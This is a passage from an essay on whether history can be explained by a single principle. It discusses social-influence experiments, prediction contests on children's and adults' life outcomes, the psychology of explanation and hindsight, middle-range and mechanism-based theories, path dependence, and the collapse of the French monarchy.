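Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2024), in *The marginal majority effect*, explain why some experiments correct themselves and others do not. Let A be the less attractive of two options and *x* its share of all choices so far. Suppose the next person chooses A with probability:

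*f*(*x*) = 0.2 + 0.5*x*

If A starts with 93 per cent, the next person chooses it with a probability of only about 67 per cent, so its share tends to fall. It keeps falling until *x* reaches 0.4, where *f*(*x*) equals *x*. Popularity influences people's choices in this example, but no head start can give A a lasting majority.

Now suppose people notice only which option is ahead, and choose A with probability 0.6 when it leads and 0.3 when it trails. If A keeps an early lead, its share will settle at about 60 per cent, even though people would prefer the other option if both were equally popular.

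Gelastopoulos and colleagues prove that the less attractive option can keep a majority whenever the marginal majority effect, *M*, is greater than the difference in appeal, *d*. The marginal majority effect is the increase in A's chances when it takes the lead. Here they rise from 0.3 to 0.6, so *M* is 0.3. The difference in appeal is the gap between the two options' chances when they are level. A's chance is then 0.45, halfway between 0.3 and 0.6, and its rival's is 0.55, so *d* is 0.1. If A's chances were only 0.45 when leading and 0.15 when trailing, *M* would still be 0.3 but *d* would be 0.4, and A would lose any lead it gained.

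Gelastopoulos and colleagues checked this against 57 questions from three experiments. The less attractive option finished ahead in at least one world on 27 of the 28 questions where *M* was greater than *d*, and on 5 of the other 29. It did so on 19 of Macy's 20 issues and on none of van de Rijt's questions. Some of those leads might have disappeared if the experiments had gone on longer.

Participants in Macy's experiment learned only which party was ahead, not by how much, so a narrow lead had as much influence as a large one. This made lasting divergence more likely. Macy and colleagues chose this design deliberately and argue that it resembles politics, where people know which party supports a policy but seldom know the exact figures. That seems right, but the design would not describe a music chart well.

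### From a few weeks to several centuries

These experiments are much stronger evidence against inevitability than against the idea that history has one main cause, because a single mechanism, imitation, produced all the different outcomes. Girard could even have cited them to support the moderate version of his theory, in which people partly copy their desires from others.

They also suggest when a defender of general laws can dismiss chance events. If one option is far better than another, *d* is large and an unlucky start should not matter for long. Cavalry gave an army such an advantage that rulers near the steppes had good reason to adopt it whatever their neighbours thought of it. Which side of the road people drive on makes almost no difference in itself, so an early chance event can settle it for centuries. Many political and religious choices probably lie in between, and nobody has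 measured *M* or *d* for them.

The experiments lasted weeks, and most participants made only a few choices, with nothing at stake. They could not argue with one another, form a party or punish dissenters. Over a longer period, people have more time to notice that they have chosen badly, but the winners also have time to build churches, schools and armies. In one version of van de Rijt's experiment, participants could choose only options that two earlier participants had picked, and some had no choice at all. The less attractive option then kept its majority on two of the seven questions. Past societies often limited people's choices in this way, so accidental outcomes may have lasted longer in history than they did in the music market. The experiments show that the same causes can lead to different results, but we can't use them to estimate how often this happened to states or religions.

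### A contest to predict children's lives

Another way to test what social scientists know is to have them predict outcomes they have not seen. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues did this in a contest called the Fragile Families Challenge, which they reported in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). The contest used data from a study of children born in large American cities around 2000, which had already led to more than 750 journal articles. The 160 teams received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. They also received six outcomes at age fifteen for half the families and had to predict the same outcomes for the rest. These included the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

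The organisers scored predictions by R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than guessing the average. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. With an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11 per cent smaller than it would be from guessing the average, and with an R² of 0.05 it is less than 3 per cent smaller. A simple model with four variables did nearly as well as the winners and better than many teams. It used the mother's race, education and marital status at the child's birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or a close substitute.

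*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) tested 484 outcomes from the same study, in case the original six were an unlucky selection. The researchers trained thousands of models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 per cent of the outcomes the chosen model was no better than guessing the average. A few outcomes were much more predictable, such as height (0.62) and household income (0.53).

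The complex models typically beat a one-variable model by only 0.01. Simple models again predicted about as well as complex ones, but this does not support a single-principle theory, because Cantrell and colleagues let the computer choose the best variable separately for each outcome. For height it chose the child's sex, which would be of little use in predicting the family's income.

### Limits of the world or of the data?

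These low scores could mean that lives depend heavily on chance, or that the researchers had the wrong data or methods. To find out, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families, including many whose children had done much better or worse at school than the best model predicted (*The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, 2023).

Prediction error has two parts. Learning error arises when a model misjudges the average outcome for people with the same recorded characteristics, and better methods or more cases can reduce it. Irreducible error arises because people with identical records still have different outcomes, so no method can remove it unless the data or the question changes.

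A girl the researchers call Bella had a stable early childhood, but her father died after the last survey used for prediction. She later dropped out of school. A boy they call Charles attended an online school and usually did well. During the term when the study recorded his grades, he worked in the basement, where he often played video games. The model predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4, but he reported 1.75. His mother then moved him back upstairs, and his grades recovered.

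"Irreducible" is slightly misleading, because some of this error depends on when the questions were asked. A survey taken a year before the grades might have recorded the death of Bella's father. But the interviewers did not find a short list of missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions, because the predictions failed for different reasons in different families.

A contest in the Netherlands provides the best evidence so far on how much social outcomes depend on chance. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how 147 researchers tried to predict which adults would have a child between 2021 and 2023. They learned from a detailed survey with known outcomes for 987 people, and some also used official records on about four million. Their methods included a language model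 trained on life histories.

The contest scored models by F1, which combines the share of predicted births that happened with the share of actual births that the model predicted. A perfect score is 1. The best model based on the survey scored 0.76, and the best based on official records scored 0.59. The two scores are not strictly comparable because births were more common in the survey sample, but the records-based model did no better after the researchers adjusted for this. The records covered thousands of times as many cases, but that did not make up for their lack of information about whether people wanted a child. A model that used only people's stated intentions scored 0.64.

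Sivak and colleagues then simulated a population in which they knew everything relevant except the luck of conception, pregnancy and contraception. The best possible score for the survey was still only between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on how many births result from failed contraception. So chance in reproduction rules out perfect prediction, but it explains only part of the gap between 0.76 and 1. Better data might close some of the rest. The true limit may be lower, because the simulation left out chance in other parts of life, such as meeting a partner or losing a job. It may also be higher, if doctors learn to predict some of what the simulation treated as luck.

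Luck of this kind has sometimes changed the history of states, as when the last duke of Prussia left no surviving son. In other cases, individual luck averages out. Cantrell and her co-authors found that scales combining several answers were somewhat more predictable than single answers, with a median R² of 0.06 against 0.02. Similarly, a theory could predict a country's birth rate well and still be useless for predicting who will have a child.

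A cause can be important even if it predicts individual outcomes poorly. Suppose half of all children are poor, and their average grade is half a standard deviation below that of the others. That is a large gap for a school system, but knowing which children are poor would explain only about 6 per cent of the variation in grades. The organisers of the American contest suggest that existing knowledge of children's lives may be correct but incomplete. This is a reasonable reading of the results, and it allows for strong general causes, but not for the claim that one of them determines how a particular life will go.

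### Why one cause can seem enough

Although single causes predict so little, people sometimes prefer explanations that rely on them. In *Simplicity and Probability in Causal Explanation* (2007), the psychologist Tania Lombrozo told participants about an alien with two symptoms. The alien could have one disease that caused both symptoms, or two other diseases that caused one each. When participants knew nothing about how common the diseases were, they strongly preferred the single-disease explanation.

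This is sensible if all three diseases are equally common and occur independently. If each affects one alien in ten, the single disease has a probability of 1 in 10 and the pair only 1 in 100. But if the single disease affects only one alien in a thousand, the pair is ten times as likely. Lombrozo varied the frequencies and found that many people still chose the single disease when the pair was more probable. Most people gave up the simpler explanation only when the odds strongly favoured the pair. People who had chosen an unlikely single disease also tended to overestimate how common it was. Completely clear information about probability could overcome the preference, so people seem to use simplicity mainly when they are unsure of the odds, as historians nearly always are.

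In later work, Michael Pacer and Lombrozo (2017) found that people judge an explanation's simplicity less by its total number of causes than by how many of those causes are themselves left unexplained. Single-principle theories can be simple in this sense even when they include many causes. Marx's theory includes technology, property, classes, laws and beliefs, but nearly all of them follow from the growth of the productive forces.

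In *Evaluating Everyday Explanations* (2017), Jeffrey Zemla and colleagues asked people to rate real explanations, many of them from an online forum where users explain difficult subjects in plain language. People tended to prefer explanations with more causes, which seems to contradict Lombrozo's conclusion. Zemla and his colleagues suggest that people want enough causes to make the outcome seem inevitable.

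In Lombrozo's experiments, the single disease always produced both symptoms, so a second cause would have added nothing. But one cause is rarely enough to explain a war or a recession, and readers can tell that something is missing when they are given only one. A further study by Zemla's team in 2023 found that people liked complex explanations more when they explained how the causes worked.

These results count against the common claim that people just want one-cause stories. A long historical theory can satisfy both preferences by starting from one principle and then describing dozens of mechanisms that seem to lead from it to each event. Toynbee's theory, for example, fills twelve detailed volumes. This is my best reading of the evidence, since none of these experiments asked people to judge a theory of history.

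### Hindsight and near misses

People also judge outcomes differently once they know what happened. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave participants a short account of the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. He listed four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group estimated the probability of each without knowing the result. Four other groups made the same estimates after Fischhoff told each group that a different outcome had occurred.

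People who did not know the result gave a British victory a probability of about a third, while those who believed that the British had won gave it more than half. Each of the other three outcomes also seemed more probable to the group that thought it had happened. The probabilities that the four groups gave to the outcomes they believed had happened therefore added up to well over 100 per cent, although only one could occur. Participants also changed their minds about which facts in the account were relevant. In another experiment, Fischhoff asked people who knew the outcome to answer as if they did not, and they still gave it too high a probability.

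Hindsight makes explaining a known outcome feel like predicting it. A theorist who knows that the British won their war with the Gurkhas can credit British discipline and weapons, and those reasons will seem stronger than they would have in 1814, before the outcome was known. If the Gurkhas had won, their courage and the hilly terrain would have seemed just as convincing as explanations.

In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow asked experts about moments when history might have gone differently, such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The experts tended to reject such scenarios when they threatened a theory they believed in. For example, someone who is sure that nuclear weapons keep the peace has a reason to deny that the crisis nearly led to war. Experts who most valued simple, conclusive explanations resisted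 most strongly.

An expert can resist a scenario by denying that the earlier event could easily have changed, or that it would have had the supposed effect even if it had. An expert can also say that history would soon have returned to the same course, as when a defender of general laws says that some other state would have taken Brandenburg's place. Any of these replies may be correct, and an expert should doubt a scenario that contradicts a theory with strong independent support. The replies become suspicious when someone uses them only against unwelcome scenarios.

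A historian who enjoys stories of narrow escapes can overestimate contingency as easily as a believer in general laws can underestimate it. Tetlock and Lebow asked experts how likely the missile crisis was, at various points, to end peacefully or in some other way. When the experts broke the violent endings down into detailed scenarios, they judged those endings more probable, and their probabilities for peace and violence added up to more than 1, as in Tetlock's exercise about Canada. The exercise weakened hindsight bias, but partly by making vivid alternatives seem too likely.

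### How enthusiasm for a theory can feed itself

Yudkowsky's essay *Affective Death Spirals* (2007) describes how admiration for a theory can grow without new evidence. Someone who likes a great idea finds it easier to believe further good things about it, and each of these makes the idea seem better still. He compares this to a nuclear chain reaction. If each favourable thought leads to *k* others on average, and *k* is less than 1, one initial thought produces this many in total:

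1 ÷ (1 − *k*)

The total is 2 when *k* is 0.5 and 10 when *k* is 0.9. If *k* reaches 1, nothing within the process stops it. As in the music market, the outcome depends on whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself.

Nobody has measured *k* for Marxism or any other theory, so the essay's argument is an analogy, not a finding. But experiments support part of it. In 2000 Melissa Finucane and colleagues found that people who read that a technology such as nuclear power had large benefits also tended to lower their estimate of its risks, although they had read nothing about risks. Their general feeling about the technology seems to have affected both judgements.

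A single-principle theory offers more opportunities for this than a narrow one because it covers nearly every subject. Someone who thinks Girard is right about jealousy may be more willing to believe him about the origin of religion. That is reasonable to the extent that the two claims are connected, but then the failure of one should also lower confidence in the other. Tetlock's findings about hedgehogs suggest that people are slow to make this correction.

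A persuasive theory can still be true. Darwin's theory of natural selection explains an enormous range of facts with few unexplained causes, and it can seem obvious in hindsight. When T. H. Huxley first understood it, he felt extremely stupid not to have thought of it himself. If a simple theory is as likely to win followers when it is false as when it is true, its popularity gives us no reason to believe or reject it.

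## What to use in place of a single principle

People who give up on a single principle still need to explain why states rise and governments fall. Social scientists have proposed theories of limited scope, explanations based on recurring mechanisms, and accounts of how early events restrict later choices. None of these shows where history as a whole is going, and some have further limits.

### Theories of the middle range

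Merton (1949), in *On Sociological Theories of the Middle Range*, recommended middle-range theories such as relative deprivation, the idea that people judge their situation by comparing themselves with others. Research on disasters found that people with larger losses more often felt better off than others, although this feeling declined at the very largest losses. Families with heavy losses often live where the damage was worst and can see neighbours who lost even more, so they may feel less deprived than common sense suggests.

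Merton noticed that middle-range theories are usually compatible with several grand theories. His theory of "role-sets" starts from the fact that one position exposes a person to conflicting expectations, as when a teacher has to satisfy pupils, colleagues and a school board. Marxists and most of their opponents can accept this. The theory can therefore still hold if Marxism fails, but its success is not evidence for Marxism.

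Merton left room for a general theory later, but he thought sociology was not ready for its Einstein because it had not yet found its Kepler. He wanted researchers to combine limited theories gradually into broader ones, since they might otherwise end up with many small theories that contradicted one another. Jedlička (2020), in *Against Grand Theories*, goes further and argues that a general theory of society is impossible in principle, partly because sociologists share no universal method or theoretical core. That seems too strong, since chemists once lacked both and later developed them.

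Merton's main rival was Talcott Parsons, whose general theory of society dominated American sociology in the 1950s. In *The Sociological Imagination* (1959, reissued 2000), C. Wright Mills called this kind of work "grand theory" and mocked it by translating long passages of Parsons into a few plain sentences. His serious objection was that Parsons explained social order by shared values and so had little to say about conflict, and therefore about historical change. Mills criticized Toynbee and Spengler separately, for forcing history into a "trans-historical strait-jacket".

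Mills preferred a collection of "working models". In the United States of the 1830s, he thought, the economy, the churches and politics all relied on free competition between independent people. Nazi Germany held together because the party, big business and the army coordinated their power. Neither model explains the other country. Mills was equally critical of researchers who collected facts without theory, and complained that a celebrated study of voters in the 1940 election never mentioned the party organisations that got them to the polls.

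### Explanation by mechanisms

Merton was rather vague about how a limited theory explains anything. Many of his successors answer that it describes a mechanism, the process by which a cause produces its effect. Jon Elster, the critic of Cohen's Marxism, defined mechanisms in the 1990s as common and easily recognised causal patterns that operate under conditions we usually do not know, or with effects we cannot predict. For example, some children of alcoholics drink heavily because they imitate their parents, while others never drink because they saw the damage. Each explanation may be correct, but we could not have used either to predict what a particular child would do.

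Elster accepted that mechanisms often explain events without predicting them. But a historian with enough pairs of opposite mechanisms can explain any outcome, much as Adler could, so a mechanism is much more useful if we know when it operates.

According to the Swedish sociologist Peter Hedström, a good explanation shows how a situation shapes people's desires, beliefs and opportunities, how these lead them to act, and how their actions combine into a social outcome. Esser (2026), in *Theories of Middle Range*, uses a similar scheme and argues that general laws can enter only at the second step, in a theory of how people act. He says that there are no general laws about social structures, and that even the claim that democracies do not fight one another depends on many other assumptions.

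The last step can produce surprises. Alexis de Tocqueville, who wrote a famous history of the French old regime, observed that discontent had grown while conditions were improving. The sociologist Raymond Boudon explained such cases with a model that works roughly like this. Twenty people can each pay one coin to compete for prizes worth five coins. They enter as long as they can expect to get their coin back, so *k* prizes attract up to 5*k* people:

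Losers = 5*k* − *k* = 4*k*, as long as *k* is no more than 4

With two prizes, ten people enter and eight lose. With three prizes, fifteen enter and twelve lose. The extra prize leaves four more people disappointed, although everyone acted sensibly. With more than four prizes, all twenty people enter, so each extra prize reduces the number of losers. Unlike Elster's example, the model implies when better opportunities should increase discontent and when they should reduce it.

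Esser also defends an old objection to Merton by the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp, who called middle-range theories a detour. Opp thought researchers should try the most general explanation available and replace it at once if it fails. This is good advice when a theory of action makes definite predictions, but otherwise a well-tested limited theory is a better place to start.

### Path dependence

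The historical sociologists Jack Goldstone and James Mahoney both defend explanations by path dependence, in which early and partly accidental events restrict what can happen later. Goldstone's best-known example is the steam engine. The first engines wasted so much fuel that they were worth running only where coal was almost free, and British miners happened to have both cheap coal and flooded pits to pump out. Once the engines were in use, engineers had a reason to improve them, and eventually made them good enough for factories and railways.

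A game shows why early events can matter more than later ones. An urn contains one red ball and one black one. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The first draw moves the share of red balls from 50 per cent to either 67 or 33 per cent. The hundredth draw moves it by less than one percentage point. The share eventually settles at a value that, at the start, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. Even someone who knows all the rules can't forecast that value before the first draw, but they can forecast it fairly well after a hundred draws.

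Mahoney distinguished self-reinforcing sequences like this one from reactive sequences, in which each event provokes the next, as when a tax leads to a riot and the riot to martial law. To call either kind path-dependent, a historian has to show more than that one event led to another. The evidence must show that other outcomes were possible at the start and that something later ruled them out.

### One chain or many considerations

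Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew a related distinction in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (GiveWell, 2014). Sequence thinking means making a decision by reasoning from a single model, in which A, B and C together imply a conclusion. Cluster thinking means looking at the decision from several perspectives and limiting the weight of any perspective that is very uncertain, however dramatic its conclusion.

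An argument that depends on a long chain of conditions is fragile, as is a theory that makes many claims. Karnofsky's example is the economist Robin Hanson's argument for having one's body frozen after death in the hope of revival. It depends on ten conditions, each of which Hanson thought was 50 to 80 per cent likely. If each is 80 per cent likely given the others, the probability that all ten hold is about 11 per cent. If Hanson overlooked an eleventh condition that is only 1 per cent likely, the probability that all eleven hold is about 0.1 per cent.

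Several separate considerations are more robust than a single principle. Suppose five independent pieces of evidence each double the odds that a government will fall. Together they turn even odds into 32 to 1, and if one proves worthless, the odds are still 16 to 1. But if all five come from historians who copied the same chronicle, they aren't independent, and together they raise the odds only to 2 to 1.

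Karnofsky claimed that cluster thinking leads to better decisions, not that it leads to better explanations. Someone can use it to decide that a policy is wise without being able to say why. He also demanded stronger evidence for conclusions that seem strange, which protects people from cranks but would have counted against Darwin in 1859.

### The charge that explanations become ad hoc

In 1991 the sociologists Edgar Kiser and Michael Hechter argued that historical sociologists were abandoning general theory and imitating historians, who care more about accurate description. They had a serious reason to worry, because causal mechanisms don't appear in the documents. A historian can read that the treasury was empty and that the king then summoned an assembly, but has to infer that one caused the other. If no general theory constrains the inference, the historian can call debt decisive in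 France, ideas decisive in America and war decisive in Russia, and it is hard to see what would count as a mistake. A general theory prevents this by specifying in advance how people act, where the theory applies and what should follow.

Kiser and Hechter repeated the charge in *The Debate on Historical Sociology* (1998), and *History / Social Science / Theory*, a paper for a 2024 conference, still argues that historical analysis makes too little use of theory. They preferred rational choice theory, which assumes that people pursue their aims by the best means they can see. Kiser used it to explain why early modern rulers often sold the right to collect taxes to private contractors. Rulers who could not supervise distant officials had good reason to accept a fixed sum from a contractor and let him keep the rest of the taxes.

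Margaret Somers replied that Kiser and Hechter expected too much from one theory. Daniel Little's *Peggy Somers’ contribution to realism* (2014) explains that she accepted rational choice as one useful approach among several, but objected to "theoretical monism", the belief that a single premise could explain a large and complex field. She argued that we can know something like a market or an electron is real from its effects, without accepting any one theory of it. This is a good answer to the view that every explanation must begin with a general theory, but it does less to stop historians from choosing their causes once they know the outcome.

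In *Explanation in Historical Sociology*, Calhoun (1998) thought rational choice theory was useful for processes that recur within capitalism, such as investment and inflation. But he thought a theory of repeatable events could not explain the rise of capitalism as a whole, because it happened only once. He wanted to combine general theories with narrative and theories of particular epochs. He also pointed out that the sociologist John Goldthorpe had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the same ideal of science. Goldthorpe argued that if sociologists aim to test general laws, they should mostly collect new data, because surviving records make poor tests.

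Historians generalise more than Kiser and Hechter acknowledged. *Historical vs. sociological explanation* (2015) observes that historians of the French and English revolutions often propose general hypotheses. Quadagno and Knapp defended detailed narratives as a source of theory in *Have Historical Sociologists Forsaken Theory?* (1992).

Kiser and Hechter were right that an explanation needs rules its author cannot change for each case. But those rules can come from several limited theories, as in Rozov's proposal, rather than from one.

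### Bigger theories and better stories

Samo Burja, who writes about the role of founders in history, still hopes for one usable theory. In *On Building Theories of History*, he admits that a complete theory would be too complex for anyone to use, but he assumes that a few causes have disproportionately large effects, so a theory of those causes would explain most of what matters.

This assumption sometimes holds. In the Seshat data, farming and war predicted the size of states better than many other proposed causes did. But the same few causes would also have to dominate religion, art and law, and nobody has shown that they do. Burja infers that nobody has found the theory yet, because anyone who had would be visibly powerful in many fields. But understanding something doesn't always bring control over it, as astronomers understand eclipses and cannot prevent them. One reader of the essay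 also suggested that history may contain no patterns that people could use to gain such power.

Burja's better point is that someone who believes great individuals make history may use technology to explain any case that does not fit, and so never notice that the first theory has failed. The same can happen to anyone who picks causes from a long list as needed.

Ayşe Zarakol, a scholar of international relations, defends large stories on different grounds. In *A world without certainty needs its own grand narratives*, she argues that everyone has such a story in mind, whether they admit it or not. Scholars who refuse to discuss theirs often build careful research on a "zombie" narrative left over from the nineteenth century. Historians would reject many of the standard stories about the past used in her own field. She agrees that grand narratives oversimplify, but thinks scholars should write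 better ones and acknowledge the time and biases that shaped them.

Calhoun's account of modernisation theory supports Zarakol's argument. The theory's followers assumed a particular version of European history and tested their predictions about other countries, but they also needed to check whether that version was right. Zarakol's argument does not require a single cause, however. Michael Mann's history of power, for example, covers thousands of years and uses four kinds of power.

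### Why a field may need stubborn people

A community of researchers can gain from members who push one idea harder than the evidence justifies. The philosopher Philip Kitcher analysed this division of intellectual labour in 1990. Suppose that ten researchers would solve a problem with a probability of 60 per cent if they all worked on the most promising theory. If eight work on it, they succeed with a probability of 55 per cent, while the other two have a 20 per cent chance with an unpopular rival. If the two attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

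1 − (0.45 × 0.80) = 0.64

The community does better when two people choose the less promising theory, even though each would choose the more promising one if they cared only about being right. This benefit differs from that of averaging forecasts, because one theory may turn out to be right and the other wrong.

In simulations published in 2010, the philosopher Kevin Zollman found that researchers who quickly share results can abandon a good theory after a few unlucky experiments. Stubborn researchers keep working on it until better evidence arrives. But when researchers were both very stubborn and poorly informed about one another's work, they were slow to agree.

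Merton defended sociology, which could not yet solve the practical problems people brought to it, by asking who would support the colt if everyone backed only the sure thing. The question applies equally well to a bold theory. Karnofsky, too, thought the world had too little sequence thinking. In his experience, as GiveWell describes it, people who rely on sequence thinking ask naive questions at first but eventually understand a subject more deeply than cluster thinkers, who begin with reasonable views but improve less.

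This is probably the best defence of people like Girard, but it justifies working on a theory, not believing it. A government that takes advice from only one stubborn researcher gets none of the benefit, and ten researchers who push the same idea do not add the variety that Kitcher's argument depends on.

### Why the French monarchy collapsed

France before 1789 is the original "old regime", and its collapse shows how these approaches differ in practice. A Marxist answer relies on one principle: trade and industry had outgrown feudal property, and the rising capitalist class overthrew the order that held it back. A list of factors might include royal debt, unfair taxes, the bad harvest of 1788, the Enlightenment, population growth and a weak king. An account based on mechanisms has to connect the events:

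1. Earlier kings had raised quick money by selling offices, many of which carried tax exemptions. Each sale reduced later revenue and added to the people who would resist reform.
2. France borrowed heavily to fight Britain in the American War of Independence. By 1788 payments on the debt took about half of royal spending.
3. The king needed new taxes, but the high courts had to register them, and privileged judges refused. In August 1788 the crown ran short of credit and agreed to call the Estates-General, an assembly that had not met since 1614.
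4. In September the high court in Paris ruled that the assembly should meet in its old form, which let the clergy and nobles outvote the commoners by two to one. A dispute between the elite and the king became a dispute between commoners and the privileged.
5. Bread prices peaked in July 1789, crowds armed themselves, and some soldiers joined them. Each act of defiance made the next one safer, and the king could no longer count on his army.

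The first step is an example of path dependence. The others rely on patterns that also occur elsewhere, such as rulers having to bargain with anyone who can refuse them money. Boudon's model may help explain why so many ambitious lawyers were ready to lead the commoners. The table shows where the three answers differ.

| Evidence | Rising capitalism | List of factors | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
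| Who led the commoners | Mainly merchants and manufacturers | Anyone | Educated people shut out by privilege |
| Why the crisis came in 1788 | Capitalism had become strong enough | Several troubles coincided | Courts and lenders refused money together |
| A similar country with strong merchants, noble privileges and sound finances | Should collapse | Could collapse or survive | Should survive |

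The first row counts against the simplest Marxist answer. In the 1950s the historian Alfred Cobban showed that lawyers and office-holders far outnumbered businessmen among the commoners' deputies. A Marxist can reply that the Revolution helped capitalists no matter who led it, but then has to show how that later benefit caused the Revolution. Elster made the same objection to Cohen.

The comparison with Britain does not settle which explanation is right. Britain owed more than France relative to its income but borrowed cheaply, because lenders trusted a parliament that could raise taxes. This fits the account based on mechanisms, but a Marxist can say that British capitalists had already won their revolution in the seventeenth century. The country described in the last row would be a much better test of the two explanations.

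The list of factors cannot fail any of these tests, and this is its main defect. Every item on it is true and relevant, but if Louis XVI had kept his throne, a historian could have listed a large army, an ancient dynasty, growing trade and a divided opposition, all just as real. Several items on the original list were also present when no revolution followed. The famine of 1709 killed far more people than the poor harvest of 1788, yet Louis XIV reigned until his death. A defender of the list may well be right that only the combination caused the revolution, but then has to name the combination and explain why a smaller one would not have been enough.

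If historians discovered that the harvest of 1788 had been normal, the list would still have five causes and look almost as convincing as before. The account based on mechanisms is easier to refute. If ministers' letters showed that the king had called the Estates-General for some reason other than money, the third step would be false, and the debt would no longer explain why the crisis began.
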